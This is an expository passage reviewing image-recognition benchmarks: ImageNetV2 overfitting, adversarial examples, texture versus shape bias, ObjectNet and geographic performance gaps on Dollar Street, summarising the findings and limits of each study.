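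On this estimate, unclear pictures account for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The rest includes any effect of adaptive overfitting and of other differences between the sets, which the data cannot separate. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the true remainder is smaller, for two reasons. Their model ignores noise from some workers being more generous than others. Also, two groups of workers approved the old images, one around 2010 and one recently, while only the recent group approved the new ones.

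The correction weakens one of the arguments from 2019, because the corrected slope of the line is 1.01 ± 0.09, which is no longer clearly above 1. A slope of 1 still means that progress on the old images carried over fully to the new ones, which is hard to reconcile with years of serious overfitting.

The models still got photographs in ImageNetV2 wrong, even though reviewers had checked every picture. The five trained people in the 2020 comparison scored only about half a point lower on it than on the original test set. Pictures that one worker in four would reject are harder for models, but mostly not for trained people.

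### More than one object, or the wrong label

Part of the drop may come from scoring. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that ImageNetV2 contains more pictures with several valid labels than the old set. They tested 315 models and let each give as many answers as a picture had valid labels, so a picture of a desk, a screen and a keyboard allowed three answers. With this scoring, the difference in accuracy between the two sets was much smaller.

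They also checked whether the networks could recognise several objects or were guessing from the scene. They pasted two to nine cut-out objects onto a black background, where nothing suggests which objects belong together, and found that networks trained with one label per image could still name several of them.

It is less clear how much this explains. Anzaku and colleagues cite the 2020 human comparison, which found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones in samples of 1,000. If models had failed on all the additional multi-label images, that would account for 4.4 points of the drop in accuracy. The multi-label images in the new set could also be more cluttered, which would account for more of the drop. But in the same human comparison, models still lost 5 points or more on ImageNetV2 when any acceptable label counted as correct.

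Wrong labels are another possible explanation. The 2026 relabelling project estimated that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabelled, despite the 33 rounds of review. If that estimate holds, at least 4% of the test set has wrong labels.

These explanations overlap, so their contributions can't simply be added together. Cluttered or mislabelled pictures tend to get fewer votes, so correcting for selection frequency already accounts for part of their effect. Together, these factors leave little of the original drop for adaptive overfitting to explain.

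*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020), which used ImageNetV2 to check its networks, cites Recht and colleagues' study as showing "significant overfitting" to the validation images, which is close to the reverse of what they concluded. The 2020 paper's example is two networks that score the same on ImageNet but differ by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2. With 10,000 images, each ImageNetV2 score has a standard error of nearly half a point, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

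### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Recht and colleagues suggest that so much reuse of the test set did so little damage because researchers only build on a result when it beats the previous one by a visible margin, which filters out most lucky gains. They also note that the networks people try are a small family of similar designs that tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chance differences to select from. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews two further ideas. One is that a test with many classes is harder to exploit, because a wrong guess reveals little about the right answer. The other, from Arora and Zhang in 2021, is to consider how long a description an expert would need to rebuild the model, if the expert knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set. A short description has little room for facts about individual test photographs.

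Fregonara and colleagues tested this directly by breaking the rule on purpose. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a network with random hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the weights change. They picked the version that scored best on a validation set and the one that scored best on the test set, then compared the two on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight networks on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all.

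Choosing which version of a network to use by its test-set score inflated the scores. But on CIFAR-10, this did not raise the score in 116 of 240 runs, nearly always because both selection methods picked the same version. The average gain on CIFAR-10 was about half the ordinary variation between runs. The rankings barely changed when the same selection method was used for every network.

The experiment did not include ImageNet, and 30 random tries are a mild form of tuning compared with a decade in which teams built on each other's scores. But it supports the 2019 finding without collecting a second test set, the source of most of the problems with ImageNetV2.

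Fregonara and colleagues recommend that researchers report such tuning openly. Their reassurance about rankings holds only when everyone tunes in the same way, because a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one that was not. Baidu's team, for example, had about four times as many tries as the rules allowed its competitors.

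## Which features the classifiers used: adversarial images and the texture experiment

A network that recognised a fish by the angler's hands could do well on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, because the two sets contain the same kind of photograph. Researchers had to change what was in the pictures to find out which features the networks relied on.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could change a network's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. To make one, they picked a wrong class l and had a computer search for the smallest change r to the image x that made the network f choose that class:

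minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search.

The search succeeded on every image tested. In one set of examples, AlexNet classified various photographs correctly but labeled all the altered versions an ostrich. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

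Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, a network still had 51% accuracy when random noise made the digits hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or networks trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

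### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum, here of the pixel values. Someone who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. If the image has n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

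ε × m × n

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing one value by 0.004, about one step of brightness, in the direction that raises the score adds only 0.00004. Changing all the values this way adds 6.0. If the score is one class's lead over another, a lead of 6 gives odds of about 400 to 1 under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.016.

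A neural network is not linear as a whole. But Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks behave almost linearly around any given picture, partly because designers choose components, such as the rectified unit, that make them easy to train. In that case, a single calculation should be enough to find a harmful change, without any search:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The cost J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and depends on the network's weights θ, the image x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how fast the cost rises as each pixel value increases. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. With ε = 0.007, this changed GoogLeNet's answer for an ImageNet photograph. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives a top-1 error of about 63–69% for ImageNet images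 altered by this method.

The method works, but the explanation is probably incomplete. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear only within small regions of the space of possible images, and its effective weights change at each border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions crossed between an ordinary image and its adversarial version and found many, which contradicts the assumption that the network is nearly linear there. The one-step direction tended to cross more regions than random directions did.

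More broadly, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the results suggest even very accurate classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different interpretation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is above zero on average, where x is the image. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change allowed to each image. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the loss. The researchers suspected that photographs contain many useful but non-robust features, and that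 people can't see them.

They tested this in three steps:

- They took a training image, such as a dog, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network called it a cat.
- They labelled the altered image "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
- They trained a new network on a whole set of such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. The table shows its percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

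| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strictest test. Every dog there might be labeled "cat", for example, so a network that relied on what people see would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their labels.

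This does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that a network trained on adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed could not learn to classify ordinary images. Gabriel Goh found that when the new labels are random, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the altered images.

It is also unclear whether the invisible patterns belong to the objects, like the fine grain of fur, or are traces of how people took and processed the pictures. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the test photographs came from the same collection. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. It also describes a study in which people guessed the machine's label for adversarial images well above chance,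 so the patterns in some kinds of adversarial image are not entirely invisible.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, which alters the training images to mislead the network as it learns and teaches it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on handwritten digits and reduced the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Researchers now compare defences on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests each model with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after the attacks. For ImageNet, the attacks can usually change each pixel value by at most 4/255, or four steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

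*VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% for the ImageNet models it covers. Their accuracy on unaltered images is 50% to 84%, while the best ordinary models exceed 90%. Robust models were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture, so the defence itself lowers accuracy. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues, since a model that stops using useful features should lose some accuracy. Thirteen years after the first report, attacks that people would barely notice still defeat even the most robust of these models on more than a third of images.

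Robust models do not necessarily classify as people do either, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

Adversarial examples show that networks use features people don't, but not which ones. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested their suspicion that convolutional networks rely more on texture (surface patterns such as fur or skin) than on shape. Most researchers had thought that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

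The texture experiment used 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. It also used 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were typically close-ups of skin or fur, and for man-made objects they showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all these pictures correctly.

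The researchers then combined the pictures by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the texture of another. One result has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. When they calculated the preferences, they left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

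Ten people took this test, out of 97 participants across the study's nine experiments. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The table gives the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
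|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Other groups of ten took the same test with different instructions. People told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. People told to go by texture still often chose the shape, which suggests that they found shape very hard to ignore.

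Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the preference for texture came from the networks' design or from ImageNet. They converted every ImageNet photograph to the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled images classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet requires little use of it.

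Training on the restyled images also helped the network cope with almost every kind of distortion the researchers tried, except blur, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was only 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets of images, then further on the ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 76.7%. The resulting network also scored 75.1 at finding objects in PASCAL VOC pictures, against 70.7 for the standard network. The 0.6-point difference in their ImageNet accuracy barely reflected this improvement in detection.

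### How far small patches go

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a classifier can do when it processes only small parts of an object at a time. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace most of the three-by-three filters, so each final response depends on one small square of the image. The network scores every class for every square and averages the scores over the image. It ignores the squares' positions, so it would score a bicycle and a heap of bicycle parts much the same.

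A BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, roughly AlexNet's level, using squares of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture. It reached 87.6% with squares of 33 by 33 pixels. Like the programs from before 2012, a BagNet classifies pictures using descriptions of patches, but it learns those descriptions instead of using hand-designed ones.

Because the model averages the patch scores, we can easily see which patches produced an answer. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. The model identified book jackets by their text, which led it to confuse them with printed T-shirts. It recognised flamingos by their beaks, and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck.

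BagNets show that much of ImageNet can be solved without global shape, but not that ordinary networks solve it that way. Brendel and Bethge found some signs that VGG-16 does. When they scrambled pictures into a kind of texture, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people had great difficulty with many of the scrambled pictures. But the scrambling method was designed to preserve statistics of a network's own internal responses, which makes this a lenient test. Deeper and more accurate networks also combined information from distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did.

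The fingers in the tench photographs are part of the scene around the fish. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) cites an experiment that removed the object from ImageNet photographs and left only the scene. Networks classified what was left far better than people did. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the label, and networks can learn it. The experiment does not measure how much a network relies on the background when the object is also present. That reliance can be small, as in the BagNet examples, where the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing.

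### Training that changes the preference

Hermann and colleagues traced much of the texture preference to a routine training step. Networks usually train on random crops of each photograph, which can be as small as 8% of its area. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its surface. When the researchers used a fixed crop from the centre instead, ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Random cropping therefore raises the benchmark score but also pushes networks towards texture.

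The researchers then added simple changes to the training images, one after another. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 in per cent. "Shape" and "texture" are shares of all answers, and many answers matched neither.

| Training, cumulative | Shape | Texture | Shape share | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion and blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
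| Noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Stronger changes, longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The networks in the first two rows are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet their shape shares differ by 11 points. The last network classifies more often by shape than by texture, although it was not trained on restyled images. Its top-1 accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes is 30.5%, compared with 22.4% for the standard network.

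The training objective, the task a network learns from, mattered less. The group trained networks on several tasks that need no class labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Some tasks raised the share of shape answers and others lowered it, but the networks still chose texture more often than shape with every task.

Architectures that did better on ImageNet generally had a weaker texture preference. VGG-16 gave 11.2% shape answers, ResNet-50 19.5% and the more accurate Inception-ResNet 23.1%. AlexNet was an exception, giving 28.2% despite being the least accurate of the four. Later work found more use of shape in models that learn from images and text together and in vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to each other. Burgert's group reviews this work in the study below.

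### The 2025 challenge

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the experiment itself. They had three main criticisms:

- The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that counted as texture may have relied on those.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once.
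- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues had already found some support for the second criticism. When they filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white, in a control experiment, the networks' bias toward texture was weaker.

Burgert and colleagues also argued that a network may follow the stronger of two conflicting cues even if it does not need that cue. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, such as that of an ear or a wheel, they used a six-by-six grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

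Twenty people and 12 models classified 800 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. This time, the people chose from written names. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
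| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture with the 2021 recipe of Wightman and colleagues more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept when local shape was disrupted. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, came closest to people.

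The columns are hard to compare because the manipulations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the six-by-six grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A gentler treatment of texture would make texture look less important than it is. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network for other reasons. Comparisons within a column are safer, and in the texture column, too, the standard ResNet-50 lost far more than people did.

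The shuffling result counts against the idea that ordinary networks work like BagNets. The pieces in the six-by-six grid are about 37 pixels wide, larger than the patches that were enough for 87.6% top-5 accuracy. A network that only collected evidence from small patches should have lost little accuracy, apart from the effect of the new edges between pieces.

Kim, Lee and colleagues criticised both studies in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) and tested the 2018 images with 88 people. They agreed fairly well on the shapes but poorly on the textures (0.73 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so many of the textures were hard to recognise. The shape share also does not measure how often a network recognises anything. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

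The measured preference for shape or texture also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in 4% of the 2018 images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%. Based on these averages, shape accounted for 16% of the answers that named either shape or texture in the first case and 40% in the second.

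Kim and colleagues built a new set with separate shape and texture images, on which people agreed much more (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture). Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shape and texture images show different classes, so the gap does not cleanly measure preference, but it is consistent with the 2018 result. The exact percentages from 2018 now look unreliable, but the finding that standard ImageNet networks relied less on overall shape than people do has held up better.

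### When a cue is a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues called texture a possible "shortcut", meaning a cue that predicts the label in the benchmark but does not make the object what it is. Fingers are a shortcut for the tench because they predict the label in ImageNet but are not part of the fish, and they are absent when it is in a river. A flamingo's beak is not a shortcut, because it is part of the bird, even though a network that uses only beaks will sometimes confuse flamingos with storks.

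Texture can be a legitimate cue or a shortcut. Strawberries and honeycombs are recognisable largely by their surfaces, and the coat is often the best way to tell two similar dogs apart. Elephant skin is also good evidence of an elephant, because it rarely appears on other animals outside style-transfer experiments. But texture is a shortcut when the object can easily appear without it, as a chair can with new upholstery.

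Whether a shortcut matters depends on the job. A program that tags anglers' photographs can recognize tench by the fingers holding them and be right nearly every time, but it would be useless for counting tench with an underwater camera.

Using such cues does not by itself show that a classifier fails to recognise objects. People use them too, as when they identify a barely visible quill by the hand that holds it. Each cue has to be tested to see whether the classifier fails without it. The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture, so it was not merely matching textures. A BagNet that used squares of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on restyled images, so it did depend on local surface patterns.

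Adversarial examples show that a network tells classes apart by a different rule than a person does, since no person would change their answer in response to the alteration. This conclusion is narrower than the one Goodfellow and colleagues drew. An attacker has to construct the alteration deliberately, and the network's answers to unaltered photographs are still as accurate as before. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network bases many of those answers on patterns that do predict the label, at least in photographs from the same source.

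A classifier that uses a shortcut can still recognise the object without it. In the 2026 cropped-object test, EVA-02 did much worse on tight crops than on whole images but still named more than half of the objects correctly.

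## Household objects in unusual positions and from around the world

Cutting an object out of a photograph removes its setting but keeps the pose in which someone chose to photograph it. Chairs in ImageNet are usually upright and in ordinary surroundings. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set that randomized the pose, camera angle and room so that none of these would help a model predict the class.

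Researchers call a systematic difference between the training images and the test images a distribution shift. When accuracy falls under such a shift, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The view is unfamiliar, as when a chair lies on its back in a bathroom.
- The object itself is unfamiliar, because it looks unlike the training examples of its class.
- The label is wrong or ambiguous, so that a sensible answer counts as an error.

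### Photographs taken to instructions

Mechanical Turk workers took the ObjectNet pictures at home with their phones. They received only the name of an object, because an example picture might have led them to choose a typical one. An animated box on the screen then showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined it up with the box. The instructions specified one of 50 rotations, one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), all chosen at random.

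The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000, showing 313 classes of object. In 23% of the submissions, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. The researchers removed these because models classify them very easily. ObjectNet has no training images, and its licence forbids training a model on the test images. ImageNet includes 113 of the 313 classes, so researchers can test unmodified ImageNet classifiers on those classes.

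Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018. All scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the 113 classes the two share. ResNet-152's first guess was right for 29% of the ObjectNet pictures. It recognised 60–80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their scores on the two did not close. Seven people asked which objects were in the scene answered correctly about 95% of the time, although that is an easier task than choosing among 1,000 classes.

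### How much the pose and the room explain

To find the cause of the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across the randomly chosen rooms, camera angles and rotations. They ranked the rooms from best to worst for each class, then averaged the ranked scores over all classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The gap was also about 15 points for camera angles, and it was 20 points for rotations. They concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop.

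The ranking step makes these gaps look larger than they are. ObjectNet has about 164 photographs of each shared class, or 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, a score based on 41 photographs has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the room made no difference, the highest of the four room scores would typically be more than ten points above the lowest. Most of the gap between rooms could therefore be luck, and the other two gaps have the same problem. Pose and setting probably matter, but these figures don't show by how much.

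The researchers also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of ObjectNet, as a one-time exception to their licence. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, to 45% with 16, and to only 50% with 64, about half the dataset. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had added about 37 points. The comparison is loose, because a network already trained on the classes has less to gain from examples. But the result counts against the third explanation. If ObjectNet's class names merely had slightly different meanings from ImageNet's, the last layer could have learned the difference from a few dozen examples. The unchanged lower layers apparently did not extract the information needed to recognise the objects in these photographs.

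People can easily recognize objects in some poses that a network misclassifies. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used pictures of upright objects, rotated objects that the network EfficientNet classified correctly, and rotated objects that it misclassified. When the picture stayed on the screen until they answered, people took two seconds on average and found the task very easy.

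### Objects cut out by hand

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the ObjectNet test mixed two tasks, finding the labelled object and recognising it. Many of the photographs show several objects, so a network may name the wrong one even if it can recognise the right one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

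Cropping the photographs to boxes around the objects raised accuracy by 10–15 points over the published figures, removing roughly a quarter to a third of the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet. When Borji ran both versions with his own code, the gain was 20–30 points, but his scores for the full photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each image. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. He calculated that even if the boxes added 30 points to the best published scores, accuracy on ObjectNet would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

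Boxes improve accuracy for more than one reason. They remove other objects, which a network could name correctly and still be marked wrong, a labelling problem. They also enlarge the object and remove clutter. In a separate experiment on ten classes of ordinary photographs, Borji trained and tested networks on the same kind of image each time. Accuracy was 67% with full pictures, 78% with boxes and 80% with the object cut out along its outline, so clutter makes the task harder even for a network trained on it.

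Cropping had the opposite effect on ImageNet. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, supervised models lost about 9 to 11 points when they saw only the largest object. The surroundings seem to help models on ImageNet and hurt them on ObjectNet, as would be expected if the models had learned which settings go with which objects. The two experiments used different models and objects of different sizes, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

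While drawing the boxes, Borji also found some wrong labels and groups of classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, hand towels and bed sheets. The 2026 relabelling project estimated that about 2% of these photographs are wrongly labelled. If that is roughly right, wrong labels can explain only a small part of the drop.

### ObjectNet scores since 2019

The gap persisted until 2018 but has since narrowed. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 98 models, from small ResNets to models trained on two billion images with accompanying text. Each extra point on ImageNet was associated with 1.46 extra points on ObjectNet. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 52 points in all, which at that rate implies a rise of about 36 points on ImageNet.

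Volkov's data give a minimum score for two recent models trained on images and text, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant. They gave the same answer on 11,916 of the 18,574 photographs, and that answer matched the label 91% of the time. Each model was therefore right on at least 58% of the photographs, twice ResNet-152's score. Their actual scores are probably well above this minimum, because it leaves out every photograph that only one of them got right.

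### How long people need to look

ObjectNet's photographs might simply be harder, in which case people should find them harder too. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), a group that included several of ObjectNet's creators, tested this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* by measuring how briefly a picture can appear and still be recognised. They took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 shared classes chosen to be easy to tell apart, and cropped them to the object. A photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing. The viewer then chose one of 50 class names, with no time limit.

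The minimum viewing time of an image is the shortest of these times at which more than half of the viewers recognise it. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. The researchers dropped 229 images with wrong annotations, bad crops or repeat viewers, which left 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images. With only seven people per duration, the time for any single image is a rough estimate, but the pattern across thousands of images is more reliable.

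The two datasets were about equally hard for people, and both consisted mostly of easy images. The researchers estimated that easy images account for almost 90% of the scores on these benchmarks. Hard images tended to show unusual examples, poor lighting or partly hidden objects.

The models' drop on ObjectNet therefore does not indicate that its photographs are harder to recognise in general. Borji had the impression that many of them were hard for people, but he was looking at whole scenes from many more classes. In the viewing-time study, twelve people repeated the test in a laboratory on 200 of the images, and when given ten seconds to look, they chose the official label almost every time. Wrong labels must be rare among these images, though choosing distinct classes had already removed many of the ambiguous cases.

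Most models were much less accurate on images with longer minimum viewing times, while people in the laboratory lost little accuracy if given enough time. The difference between a model's ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was also larger on hard images. Mayo and colleagues then compared small and large versions of the same models. In most model families, the larger versions narrowed this difference on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. Only CLIP's larger versions narrowed it on both. Because benchmarks contain so few hard images, a model can gain many points without getting better at recognizing those images.

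It is less clear what makes an image hard. Networks learned the hard images later in training, and smaller adversarial changes could alter their answers on these images. But the researchers found no correlation between viewing times and existing annotations of pose, lighting and similar properties in ImageNet. They describe hard images as unusual in many ways, so an unfamiliar angle is at best one reason among several.

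### Soap in Nepal

ObjectNet varied the position of household objects, but the objects themselves also differ between households. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of household item. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a ResNet with 78.8% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. People judged whether any of a system's five guesses matched the label.

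Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and all six systems were less accurate for poorer homes. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. For example, all six systems identified soap from a home in Nepal as food, while their guesses for soap from a British home included sinks, taps and a soap dispenser.

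DeVries and colleagues thought the main reasons were that the items look different and appear in different settings, as when a toothbrush is kept in a home without a bathroom. The training data are a likely explanation. The researchers traced ImageNet pictures that came from Flickr and found few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Searching in English adds to the problem, because a Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns pictures that look quite different from those for the English word.

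All the judges lived in the United States, so they may have been less familiar with some of the items. The researchers looked into this and believed it had very little effect on the results.

### Whether ImageNet progress reached these homes

Richards and colleagues asked whether better ImageNet models also did better on photographs from around the world. For each test set, they fitted a straight line to the scores of their 98 models. Its slope is the number of points gained on that test set for each extra point on ImageNet.

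| Test set | Points gained per ImageNet point | Total gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 37.7 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 |
| Art and other renditions | 1.50 | 73.4 |

A model that leads by 10 points on ImageNet would be expected to lead by about 15 points on ObjectNet but only 5 on Dollar Street. On GeoDE, a second worldwide collection with 61,000 photographs of 40 classes, the total gain was 33.5 points. ImageNet progress carried over to these photographs, but the researchers calculated that models improved about 2.5 times as fast on the standard test sets.

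They also reported that the gap between regions had more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. This is a poor measure of the change, because a model that gets little right anywhere cannot have a large gap in points between Europe and Africa. Comparing the best CLIP model with ordinary ResNets is more informative, and shows that the gap widened slightly. On Dollar Street, the ResNets' accuracy was on average 14.5 points lower for Africa than for Europe, and the CLIP model's was 17.0 points lower. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose by more than the gap did, so the best models almost certainly improved on photographs from Africa too, though by less than on those from Europe.

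### Different objects or different labels

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) used human annotations of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs to investigate what the models were getting wrong. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical pictures of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, texture and lighting. They chose texture for 10.2% of the pictures from low-income homes but only 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Most other factors hardly varied with income.

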